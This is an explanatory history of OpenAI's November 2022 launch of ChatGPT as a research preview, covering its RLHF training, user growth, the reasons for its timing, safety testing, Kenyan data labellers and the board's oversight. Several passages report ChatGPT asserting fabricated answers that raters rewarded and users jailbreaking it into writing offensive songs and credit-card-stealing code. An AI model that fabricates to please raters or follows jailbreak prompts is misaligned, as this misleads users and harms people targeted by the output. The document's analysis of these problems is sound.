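# Looking back on the launch of ChatGPT as a "research preview" in November 2022

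## What OpenAI released, and how many people came

ChatGPT is a computer program that answers typed questions and requests in conversation. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, put it on the web on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview", meaning a free, unfinished version released to the public to gather feedback. Within five days it had a million users. The people who built ChatGPT and the journalists who have since investigated it agree on most of what happened that week, but they disagree about why OpenAI released it then, whether the company prepared and oversaw the release carefully enough, and how far the release started the race between AI companies that followed.

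OpenAI had about 300 employees at the time. Its founders had set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled it, although a company with a cap on its investors' returns now did the commercial work. Microsoft, its main partner, supplied money and computing power. OpenAI sold access to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text by predicting it. Its customers were mostly software developers, who used an API, an interface that let them build the models into their own products.

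*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history published in MIT Technology Review in March 2023, interviewed four OpenAI employees who had worked on ChatGPT: John Schulman, a cofounder; Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want; Liam Fedus, a scientist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy. They were recalling events from three months earlier, and all four were talking about their own employer. The journalist Karen Hao, writing from outside the company, drew on about 260 interviewees for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), but neither OpenAI nor its chief executive, Sam Altman, cooperated, so his side has to come from other sources. Sworn testimony followed in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the suit that Elon Musk, another cofounder, brought against the company and its leaders. Unlike people giving interviews, the witnesses could be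 punished for lying, though some of them also wanted to win the case. OpenAI's own people have also continued to look back on the launch, which they already knew had been a triumph. Fedus and three colleagues did so in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and the company's president, Greg Brockman, did so in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026.

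### The announcement

The company announced ChatGPT in a blog post and a few tweets. In the post, OpenAI (2022) introduced a model that could answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. OpenAI said it was releasing the model to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT would be free to use "during the research preview".

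Much of the post lists ChatGPT's faults. OpenAI wrote that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It was wordy, and it could fail on a question but answer correctly after a slight rewording. When a request was ambiguous, it usually guessed at the meaning, though ideally it would have asked. It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and OpenAI expected its automatic content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text. Users could report bad answers through the interface and enter a feedback contest for up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI presented the release as the latest step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing systems in stages and correcting them based on what it learns from real use.

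Altman was similarly modest in his launch-day tweets, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) later reprinted. He called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release", but he also wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think". So he was modest about this particular model, but not about the idea of talking to computers. The phrase "low-key research preview", which appears in nearly every later account, came from OpenAI's staff; the launch post says only "research preview".

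### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a family of language models that finished training in early 2022. Before further training, such a model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because the text it learned from contains questions followed by either. To turn the model into an assistant, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. The company had already used RLHF for InstructGPT, a line of models that follow written instructions, which had been available to developers since January 2022.

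OpenAI first trained the model to imitate the assistant's part in example conversations. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the older InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue.

Next, OpenAI took conversations the trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model produce several alternatives, and asked the trainers to rank them. In an invented example, someone asks why their bread did not rise. Answer A is "Your yeast was dead." Answer B names two usual causes, old yeast and a cold kitchen, and explains how to test yeast in warm water. Answer C is a paragraph on the history of baking. A trainer might rank them B, A, C, from best to worst.

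Nobody can rank every answer a chatbot will ever give, so OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which reads an answer and returns a number. In the standard version of the method, the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a trainer would prefer one answer to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If B scores 2 and A scores 0, the predicted chance that a person prefers B is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until predictions like this fit the rankings people gave.

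In the last step, the chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization made small adjustments to the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answers became more likely. OpenAI ran this process several times.

Several of the faults listed in the announcement follow from this procedure. Nothing in the reinforcement stage checks whether the advice about yeast is right. OpenAI wrote that there was "currently no source of truth" at that point, and a fluent wrong answer can score well if the trainer does not spot the error. In the imitation stage, trainers write answers from what they know, and a model that lacks those facts learns to assert something anyway. The wordiness came partly from trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. The model picked up the stock opening "As a language model trained by OpenAI" without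 anyone instructing it to. Leike told Heaven that the raters had ranked it highly.

A few details in the oral history need correcting against the post. Heaven describes RLHF as teaching the model which responses "human users" prefer, but OpenAI's trainers did the ranking for ChatGPT, and the public had no part in it before launch. Leike recalled that the comparisons all went into one training run, but the post describes repeated rounds. The article also describes the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a tuned version of GPT-3.5. That is doubtful, at least for the first InstructGPT models, because OpenAI says GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022.

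### Why the staff thought little of it

Most of this was old to the people who had built ChatGPT. Leike said in the oral history that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously", and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. (Altman said about ten months, which fits the date in the post better.) Schulman said the raw abilities of ChatGPT and its predecessors did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare models. Fedus said the changes were some added conversational data and a slightly adjusted training process, and that the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

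Another reason for the lack of excitement was that OpenAI already had GPT-4, a much stronger model that it would release in March 2023. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and that whenever a new model arrives, the staff see only flaws in the old one. He described his failure to foresee that people would want GPT-3.5 as a "prediction error". He had made a similar remark to Forbes in February 2023, which Willison quotes: "None of us were that enamored by it."

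One pair of samples in the announcement suggests a difference between the models that the benchmark scores didn't capture. OpenAI asked both models to tell about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had made the trip and imagined what would have surprised him. This is only one example, and companies pick their best ones. Still, anyone can see the difference without knowing anything about language models, and staff who compared the two by test scores had less reason to notice it.

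### The bets and the servers

Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, that some OpenAI employees had started a betting pool on how many users would come in the first week. One employee said the highest guess was 100,000. They also reported that many other employees, including people in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. Hao's book gives guesses from thousands to tens of thousands of users by the end of the first weekend, and adds that OpenAI had provisioned servers for 100,000. The two reports are not independent, because the Atlantic article drew on Hao's research for the book, as Willison pointed out in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* when the article appeared.

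OpenAI staff described similar expectations to The Verge. In an internal Slack poll, most predictions fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The suggestion of a million does not quite match the betting pool's top guess of 100,000, but the pool and the poll may have been separate, or the million may have been a remark rather than a bet. Nick Turley, who managed the product, expected to shut ChatGPT down after about a month. He told the writer Stephen Witt that it was "a learning demo that we would wind down".

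Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days, ten times both the highest bet in the pool and the number the servers were set up to handle.

In January 2023, Altman said in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", meaning a tenth of the hype and a tenth of the users. He did not say which user count he had in mind. A tenth of the users from the first five days would be 100,000, the top of the staff's range. A tenth of the tens of millions ChatGPT had by the time of the interview would be several million, well above any guess in the pool. He said he had been "miscalibrated", because he thought the step from the models already on the API to ChatGPT should have been predictable.

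Users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch, while OpenAI's researchers slept. Christina Kim, one of those researchers, remembered the monitoring dashboards of that period as "just always red", and users often saw a message that ChatGPT was at capacity. The launch came in the same week as NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and The Verge reports that people there soon talked of nothing else.

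Brockman's account in Stratechery is the most specific about what went wrong. One of the worst bottlenecks was the login system. Another was the code that ran the model for the public, which was fairly inefficient. The research side already had faster code, and a group of staff dropped other work to move it into the public service. By his account, one system after another failed for about a month as demand grew. At the start of February 2023, OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription that promised faster and more stable service.

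### Counting the users

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, was an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not a number from OpenAI. Krystal Hu's Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the estimate, along with the analysts' comment that they could not recall "a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". According to figures Hu cited, TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

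UBS used web traffic data, at least partly from Similarweb, a firm that estimates visits to websites. The data showed about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. The bank's own monthly figure was higher than the headline number. IoT World Today's *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives it as 123 million unique visitors, up 116 percent in a month, which implies about 57 million in December, the number Gizmodo reported. A count of unique visitors differs from a count of people with accounts, because someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and again on a laptop may count twice, and someone who looks at the page and leaves still counts once.

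The New York Times reported a lower figure in February 2023. Citing two people with knowledge of the numbers, it said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought this much more reliable than the total of 100 million built on Similarweb's data, which he described as estimates from people's browser extensions. The two sets of numbers conflict, because every visitor makes at least one visit. There cannot have been 13 million daily visitors and only five million daily visits in the same weeks, unless the sources meant different things by a visit. The Times's sources seem more reliable because they had access to the company's own counts, although they were anonymous. It is safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by the end of January. The figure of 100 million may be right, but it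 should always be described as an estimate.

OpenAI's later figures count weekly rather than monthly users. At the company's developer conference in October 2025, Altman put weekly users at more than 800 million, up from the 100 million OpenAI had announced in November 2023 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who visits once a month is in every monthly total but absent from most weekly ones. So the November 2023 figure neither confirms nor refutes the estimate of 100 million monthly users that January. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion, which may include users of products besides ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

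### Explanations for the popularity

Altman credited the dialogue format. He told StrictlyVC that he had long believed people would want to interact with these models through conversation, and that OpenAI had kept urging its API customers to build a chat product until it gave up and built one itself. Schulman similarly said that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users can go back and forth with it until they get what they want. Fedus credited the conversational training data, which had helped more than the team expected. All three pointed to ChatGPT's conversational form rather than greater raw ability, which fits the flat benchmark scores.

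Dialogue can hardly account for all of ChatGPT's popularity, because OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 and, according to The Verge, generated virtually no buzz. Unlike that stage demonstration, ChatGPT was something people could try at home, and some Reddit users were shocked that it was free. The price also mattered to Jasper, a company that sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's models. In January 2023, an interviewer brought up a report that Jasper now had to find a new reason for existing, and Altman understood the trouble to be that ChatGPT was free. People could already pay for much of this technology before ChatGPT, but far fewer did so than later used ChatGPT.

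OpenAI changed the interface, the training and the price at once, so we can't tell from the launch how much each of them mattered. "Like, honestly, we don't understand," Leike told Heaven when asked about it three months later.

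## Why OpenAI released it when it did

Until the middle of November 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then an executive told staff to get a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" ready in two weeks. The New York Times reported this in February 2023, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the company, in a column that also ran in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. According to the column, ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the instruction, so staff were told around 17 November.

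The timetable is fairly well established, because employees who gave their names agree on it. According to The Verge, which interviewed four of them, Schulman made the final decision with two weeks left in November, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to get the release out. The reasons for the timing are less certain. Staff say that OpenAI wanted to learn from users, or that it wanted practice before GPT-4. Reporters with anonymous sources say that it had heard a rival was working on a chatbot.

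### Doubts about the chatbot

The order came as a surprise partly because OpenAI had nearly given up on this chatbot. It began as a research tool. GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, often failed to produce what users wanted, and one team thought a chatbot would be a good way to fix that because people's replies would show whether it had done well. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) dates the start of this work to early 2022.

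Testers liked the result less than OpenAI had hoped. Brockman told Kahn that the company then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields, but that this also ran into trouble, partly because it lacked the right training data. It went back to the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Brockman admitted that he had thought at the time, "I don't know if this is going to work".

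He told Forbes more bluntly that nobody had been "that enamored" of the chatbot, adding, "None of us were like, 'This is really useful.'" According to the Forbes account, which Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn. They brought it back in November, after the specialised alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had created widespread excitement about AI.

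The team also argued about what kind of product to make. As the model's limitations became obvious, some people wanted a narrower tool that would help with meetings, writing or coding. Schulman wanted to keep it general. Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, gave one argument for Schulman's side on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025). He said a program that could handle any request was closer to artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. The failure of the expert bots must have helped Schulman too, since it left the general chatbot with less competition.

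OpenAI had good reasons to hesitate. The team thought of chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedent. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had just withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days because it made up research. Kim and Fedus remember colleagues who wanted to wait for something more polished, and GPT-4 was the obvious candidate. Chen recalled that on the last night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen says whether to launch at all was still "a real decision" at that point.

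### What the testers thought

Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that OpenAI had about 200 testers for the pre-release version and "had to pay them to use it". This fits his comment to Kahn in January 2023 that it wasn't clear to testers what they should talk to the chatbot about. But Fedus told Heaven in March 2023 that the private beta "had given us confidence" that people might really enjoy the product. Schulman said OpenAI had been testing earlier versions for a few months and that testers had positive impressions.

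Both accounts can be true, partly because they may be about different people. According to The Verge, Turley emailed each of about 50 friends and family members every day to ask how they were getting on. Fedus couldn't recall exact figures, but thought about 10 percent of them, or five people, used the chatbot daily. Kim remembered two friends, both company founders, who used it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Most of the group evidently didn't need a chatbot every day, even though a few used it heavily.

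Payment also matters, because someone can be paid to test a program, honestly say they like it, and never open it again when the money stops. Brockman acknowledged that there were signs of demand for anyone "close to the details", and Fedus and Schulman were closer than most because they had worked on the chatbot.

Fedus's word "confidence" is harder to accept as it stands. He said in the same answer that he had known the odds were against them, and most of his colleagues had expected few users. ChatGPT was already a hit when he spoke to Heaven in March, so he could easily have remembered a mild hope from November as confidence.

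### Learning from users

OpenAI said at the launch that it wanted to see what people would do with the model, and this is the explanation its staff have repeated most often. Agarwal gave Heaven the same reason, and Schulman told him, "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it." On the podcast, Turley said the team had been "adamant to get feedback and data as quickly as we could", and had kept the product small for that reason. ChatGPT launched without a record of past conversations, although the team expected people to want one, and it was the first thing users asked for. The team could also have spent two more weeks training a better model, but Turley was glad it hadn't, because it learned so much from the release.

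Within weeks of the release, OpenAI was changing ChatGPT in response to complaints, for example about long-winded answers. This supports the idea that OpenAI released it partly to get feedback. If feedback had been only a pretext, OpenAI would have had less reason to act on it so quickly.

Wanting feedback doesn't explain the timing, since OpenAI could have learned from users in September or January. Turley called the approaching holidays a "natural forcing function", meaning a ready-made deadline. That could explain why a team that had already decided to release something that year would hurry to finish it, but not why the plan changed in mid-November, since the holiday dates were known all year. Turley also told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship ChatGPT just before a holiday week had he known how big it would be.

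The New York Times's sources gave a version of this motive that better explains the timing. They said executives thought that quickly releasing something with an old model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. GPT-4 was nearly ready, so the old model had to be released soon if it was to come out first.

### Practice for GPT-4

Brockman also cited GPT-4 when he explained the timing in 2026, but his concern was infrastructure. He told Stratechery that it had been obvious from the first conversation with GPT-4 that it would change the world. Before releasing it, he wanted "battle-tested" infrastructure, meaning machines and software that had already handled real users. ChatGPT would provide that test, so the infrastructure would be ready when GPT-4 came out in March, after some months of testing and tuning.

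This helps explain why OpenAI released a model its own staff found disappointing even though it already had a far better one. It was better to discover problems such as a failing login system with the model OpenAI cared less about, and the launch did expose weaknesses of that kind.

A company seriously practising for a world-changing release would probably have prepared more than OpenAI did. It had not even moved its faster code over from the research side, and Turley said on the podcast that "nothing was really set up to run a product". Perhaps Brockman had a small trial in mind, since he also said he didn't expect ChatGPT to take off.

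Brockman gave this explanation almost four years after the launch. In January 2023, he had told Kahn that OpenAI fell back on the general chatbot because other things had failed. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the failure of the expert bots could explain which product OpenAI chose, and the need for practice could explain why Brockman was willing to ship it despite his doubts. But the earlier account describes the release as a last resort, while the later one makes it part of a plan. The earlier account deserves more weight because it is closer to the events and less flattering to the company.

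### The rumour about Anthropic

According to the New York Times, some OpenAI executives worried that rival companies would upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. The Times did not say which companies, but Hao's book names Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers. In her account, rumours of an Anthropic chatbot led OpenAI's executives to ship Schulman's GPT-3.5 chat model within two weeks.

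In June 2026, Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang gave a similar account in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Daily Sabah also ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022 and told staff to have a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

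The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which marked the third anniversary of the launch, says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and wanted to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. It adds that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product.

These reports agree on several points, including the two weeks and the earlier plan for 2023, but they may share sources. Nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether the three people who spoke to the New York Times are among the four who spoke to Reuters, and The Atlantic had published Hao's earlier reporting on OpenAI. The New York Times column is the most useful because it appeared about two months after the launch, when memories were fresh and few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic. It mentions Anthropic only as a company raising money. So there is early evidence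 that OpenAI feared being beaten by a competitor, but the evidence that it feared Anthropic in particular came later.

The accounts differ over who made the decision. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and pushed for an early release alongside Altman, because both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Reuters reported that Altman gave an order after hearing about a competitor. These accounts could both be true. Some OpenAI employees had been working on a "super-assistant", while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. If Altman suddenly wanted a chatbot in two weeks, Schulman could have provided one, since Kim says much of the system was already built. The separate projects might also explain why Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot, while Schulman remembered months of testing.

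The rumour was only half right, since Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but was not about to release it. According to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, the founders withheld Claude from the public because they feared starting an AI race. This is still consistent with the story, since Altman only had to believe that a release might be coming.

No one appears to have confirmed the rumour story under their own name or specifically denied it. OpenAI declined to comment for the New York Times column, and Schulman did not respond to Reuters. An Anthropic employee has said that Hao is not, in their experience, a reliable source on Anthropic, but did not mention this episode. Someone at Anthropic would also be badly placed to judge the story, which is about what people at OpenAI had heard and how they reacted.

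### Customers and investors

In a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, Altman said OpenAI made a chatbot because its API customers had not built a chat product. That doesn't explain the release date, and he did not mention Anthropic. But it shows that Altman thought a chatbot was an obvious product for somebody to build, which would have made a rumour about a rival easy to believe. OpenAI would also have earned API revenue from a customer's chatbot but not from Anthropic's.

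Kahn also raised the possibility, which he attributed to "a cynic", that OpenAI timed the release to help it raise a large sum from investors, which it was in the middle of doing. The company needed money. Documents that Fortune saw projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, on revenue of less than $30 million. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. None of the people who have described the decision, named or unnamed, say that the funding round was a factor, and a free preview that the staff expected few people to use would have been an odd way to impress investors.

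### How the reasons fit together

OpenAI could have had both motives. The New York Times's sources attributed both the fear of rivals and the wish for feedback to the company's top executives, and The Atlantic attributed both to Altman. Most likely, OpenAI already had reasons to release a modest chatbot eventually, and worry about a competitor led it to do so within two weeks. None of the other proposed explanations accounts for the suddenness. The failure of the specialised bots comes closest, but OpenAI could have responded to that by waiting for GPT-4, as it had planned.

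The weak spot in this account is that its most important part, the claim that a rumour about a competitor hastened the release, rests on anonymous sources. Schulman, Fedus, Agarwal and Turley all spoke on the record about wanting to learn from users, and Brockman did so about practising for GPT-4. An employee can say in public that the company wanted feedback, but would find it awkward to say that it rushed out a product because of a rumour. The named witnesses therefore had a reason to leave the rumour out, so their silence is weak evidence against it.

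Hindsight has probably affected both sides' accounts. OpenAI's people have an appealing story about a modest experiment that became a worldwide success, and Altman was still telling it on the fourth anniversary. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he called the 2022 release a "bumbling preview". The people who spoke to Reuters in 2026 were recalling November 2022 after Anthropic had become OpenAI's chief rival, and while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would be natural for them to exaggerate Anthropic's role. An internal message from that November mentioning Anthropic would do more to settle the question than any further interview.

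## Whether the safety preparation and oversight were adequate

Two weeks left little time for new safety work, and the people who built ChatGPT didn't think it needed much. According to Heaven, they did nothing different to prepare, because they had used familiar techniques and felt the standard they had set for earlier models was high enough. Critics think that standard was too low for a product anyone could use, and two former directors have complained that management did not tell the board about the launch in advance.

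### The tests before launch

Agarwal said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk". GPT-3.5 was already publicly available, and she considered it "safe enough". ChatGPT had also learned from its human raters to refuse many requests.

OpenAI did some red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users with early access sent feedback. The testers got unwanted answers out of ChatGPT, but Agarwal said GPT-3.5 produced all of those too. She said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

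Schulman's main worry was that ChatGPT made things up. The team decided it could release the model as long as it was more truthful and safer than existing language models. "Limited evaluations" suggested it was "a bit" better on both counts. Heaven's article doesn't say what those evaluations measured, how many outsiders took part in the red-teaming or how long they spent on it, so it is hard to tell how thorough the testing was.

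### The same model with more users

The team's reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. GPT-3.5 was already public, and it was safe enough.
2. ChatGPT gave the same kinds of bad answers as GPT-3.5, and somewhat fewer of them.
3. So releasing ChatGPT would add no serious new risk.

This only works if the risk depends on the model alone. It also depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. A rough way to estimate the harm in a month is

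harm = N × q × p × h

where N is the number of users, q is how many requests each one makes, p is the chance that a request gets a harmful answer, and h is the average damage a harmful answer does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that products built on GPT-3.5 had 100,000 users who each made 20 requests a month, and that one answer in 1,000 was harmful. That would be 2,000 harmful answers. If ChatGPT halved the rate but had 30 million users, it would give 300,000.

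OpenAI's tests addressed p. They couldn't reveal N and gave little information about h, which depends on what people do with the answers. A developer building a product on a language model has some reason to check its output, but a student with a deadline may not. Agarwal made a similar point in March 2023, when she said a search engine needs very different behaviour from a "playful chatbot".

In the team's defence, hardly anyone at OpenAI expected more than 100,000 users. With that many users in the example above, ChatGPT would have given 1,000 harmful answers, half as many as the older products. So the argument was reasonable if the forecast was right. But OpenAI was putting a free program on the open web, and it doesn't seem to have planned for more users than it forecast. It could, for example, have limited sign-ups until it knew how people were using the program. The larger number of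 users shows that OpenAI needed to prepare better, but not that it should have held ChatGPT back, because more users also meant more benefits.

Another weakness of Schulman's test was that it was relative. If each new model only has to be a little safer than those already available, a company can keep passing its own test without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### What users found

By March 2023, users had got ChatGPT to produce songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Many of the bad answers came from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Agarwal said the bad answers were not a great surprise, because people had to use "convoluted methods" to get them. But in the same interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got around the refusals. A convoluted prompt becomes easy to use once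 somebody posts it online, which is another reason the number of users matters.

Agarwal admitted that the model was "still very biased". Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT", and that OpenAI could have made better decisions when it collected the training data.

Leike said it is very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before people start using a system, so OpenAI put a lot of effort into monitoring its use and responding. He added that a company should still deal in advance with the problems it does foresee. By that standard the team did not do very well, because it knew about jailbreaks, bias and fabrication before the launch. Of the problems the four discussed, only the interest in ChatGPT's politics seems to have surprised them. They mainly failed to predict ChatGPT's popularity, which, as Agarwal put it, made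 known issues "bubble up and become critical".

After the launch, OpenAI began using adversarial training against jailbreaks. One chatbot writes prompts meant to make another break its rules, and OpenAI adds the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that ChatGPT will learn to ignore them. Leike expected this to make jailbreaking much harder but didn't know whether the problem would ever go away entirely. OpenAI could presumably have done some of this earlier, though real users gave it better examples.

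Leike later became one of OpenAI's best-known critics. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). He was talking about the company in general, so he wasn't retracting what he had told Heaven about ChatGPT.

### The trust and safety team

A company that plans to monitor use and react to problems needs enough staff to do so. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that summarises Hao's book, says OpenAI's trust and safety team had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT took off and could not monitor millions of users. After five days, a dozen people would have had more than 80,000 users each. The staffing figure is only a rough guide, because it is second-hand and the blog is scathing about OpenAI, but even a team ten times as large could have read only a tiny share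 of the conversations.

The team had experience, at least at the top. Dave Willner, whom Integrity Institute's *GPT4* introduces as OpenAI's head of trust and safety, had previously run community policy at Facebook and Airbnb. But users found many of the faults. Leike said that OpenAI learned of some bad answers because they went viral on Twitter and of others because people contacted the company privately. Although this works well for catching something like an outrageous song, it is a poor way to detect misuse, since someone who has obtained working malware has no reason to report it.

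The Atlantic's report that some safety staff didn't know about the launch also suggests poor preparation, but its wording, which Willison quotes, is vague. People "in safety functions" could mean the staff who had to deal with abuse, or researchers who studied the dangers of future models and had no part in running a website. Either way, Leike can't have literally meant that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, unless some of them tested it without knowing it was about to come out.

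### The labellers in Kenya

A year before the launch, OpenAI had begun working on an automatic filter for toxic text, which needed examples that people had labelled by hand. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. A program trained on the labelled passages could recognise similar text and block it before it reached a user. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detection tool that it eventually built into ChatGPT. This labelling was separate from ranking the chatbot's answers for RLHF.

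Perrigo interviewed four workers, all anonymously, and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. About three dozen people worked in three teams, on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers.

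Three of the workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood one-to-one counselling was available.

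Sama ended the arrangement eight months early and delivered its last labels in March 2022. It said the reason was that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories for a separate project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. The workers told Perrigo that their managers had instead cited Time's critical article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs.

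These contracts show that OpenAI was preparing for toxic output long before anyone ordered a chatbot to be built in two weeks, which counts in its favour. But the labels covered only sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so a filter trained on them would not have caught invented facts. Labelling also required difficult judgements. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which the victim's consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply. OpenAI also made its users safer partly by having badly paid people read the worst material, and its staff did not mention this when they described their preparations to Heaven.

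### The comparison with GPT-4

OpenAI took more care over GPT-4 than over ChatGPT. Brockman told Stratechery that the company waited six months after finishing GPT-4 to launch it. OpenAI also published a system card, which described the risks testers had found in the model and what the company had done about them. For ChatGPT, it published only the list of limitations in the launch post.

The difference in testing time between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is smaller than it looks. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for about eight months by Altman's count, and testers had used earlier versions of the chatbot for a few months. Brockman also wanted reliable infrastructure before GPT-4 was released, so safety was not the only reason to hold it back.

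Still, the comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to prepare a release more carefully, and that it based its level of care mainly on how capable the model was. That makes sense for dangers that only a stronger model poses, such as expert help with a crime, but less so for bias and made-up facts, because a weak model with millions of users can do more of that damage than a strong one with a few thousand.

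### What the board knew

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were supposed to oversee the company. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, first said publicly in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and obviously knew about the launch.

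Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* saw in May 2026. According to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said she had found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". This led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. Business Insider's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, also doesn't have her hearing about the release from Altman, but it says she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

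Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But Toner, who has no such connection, agrees with her on the main fact.

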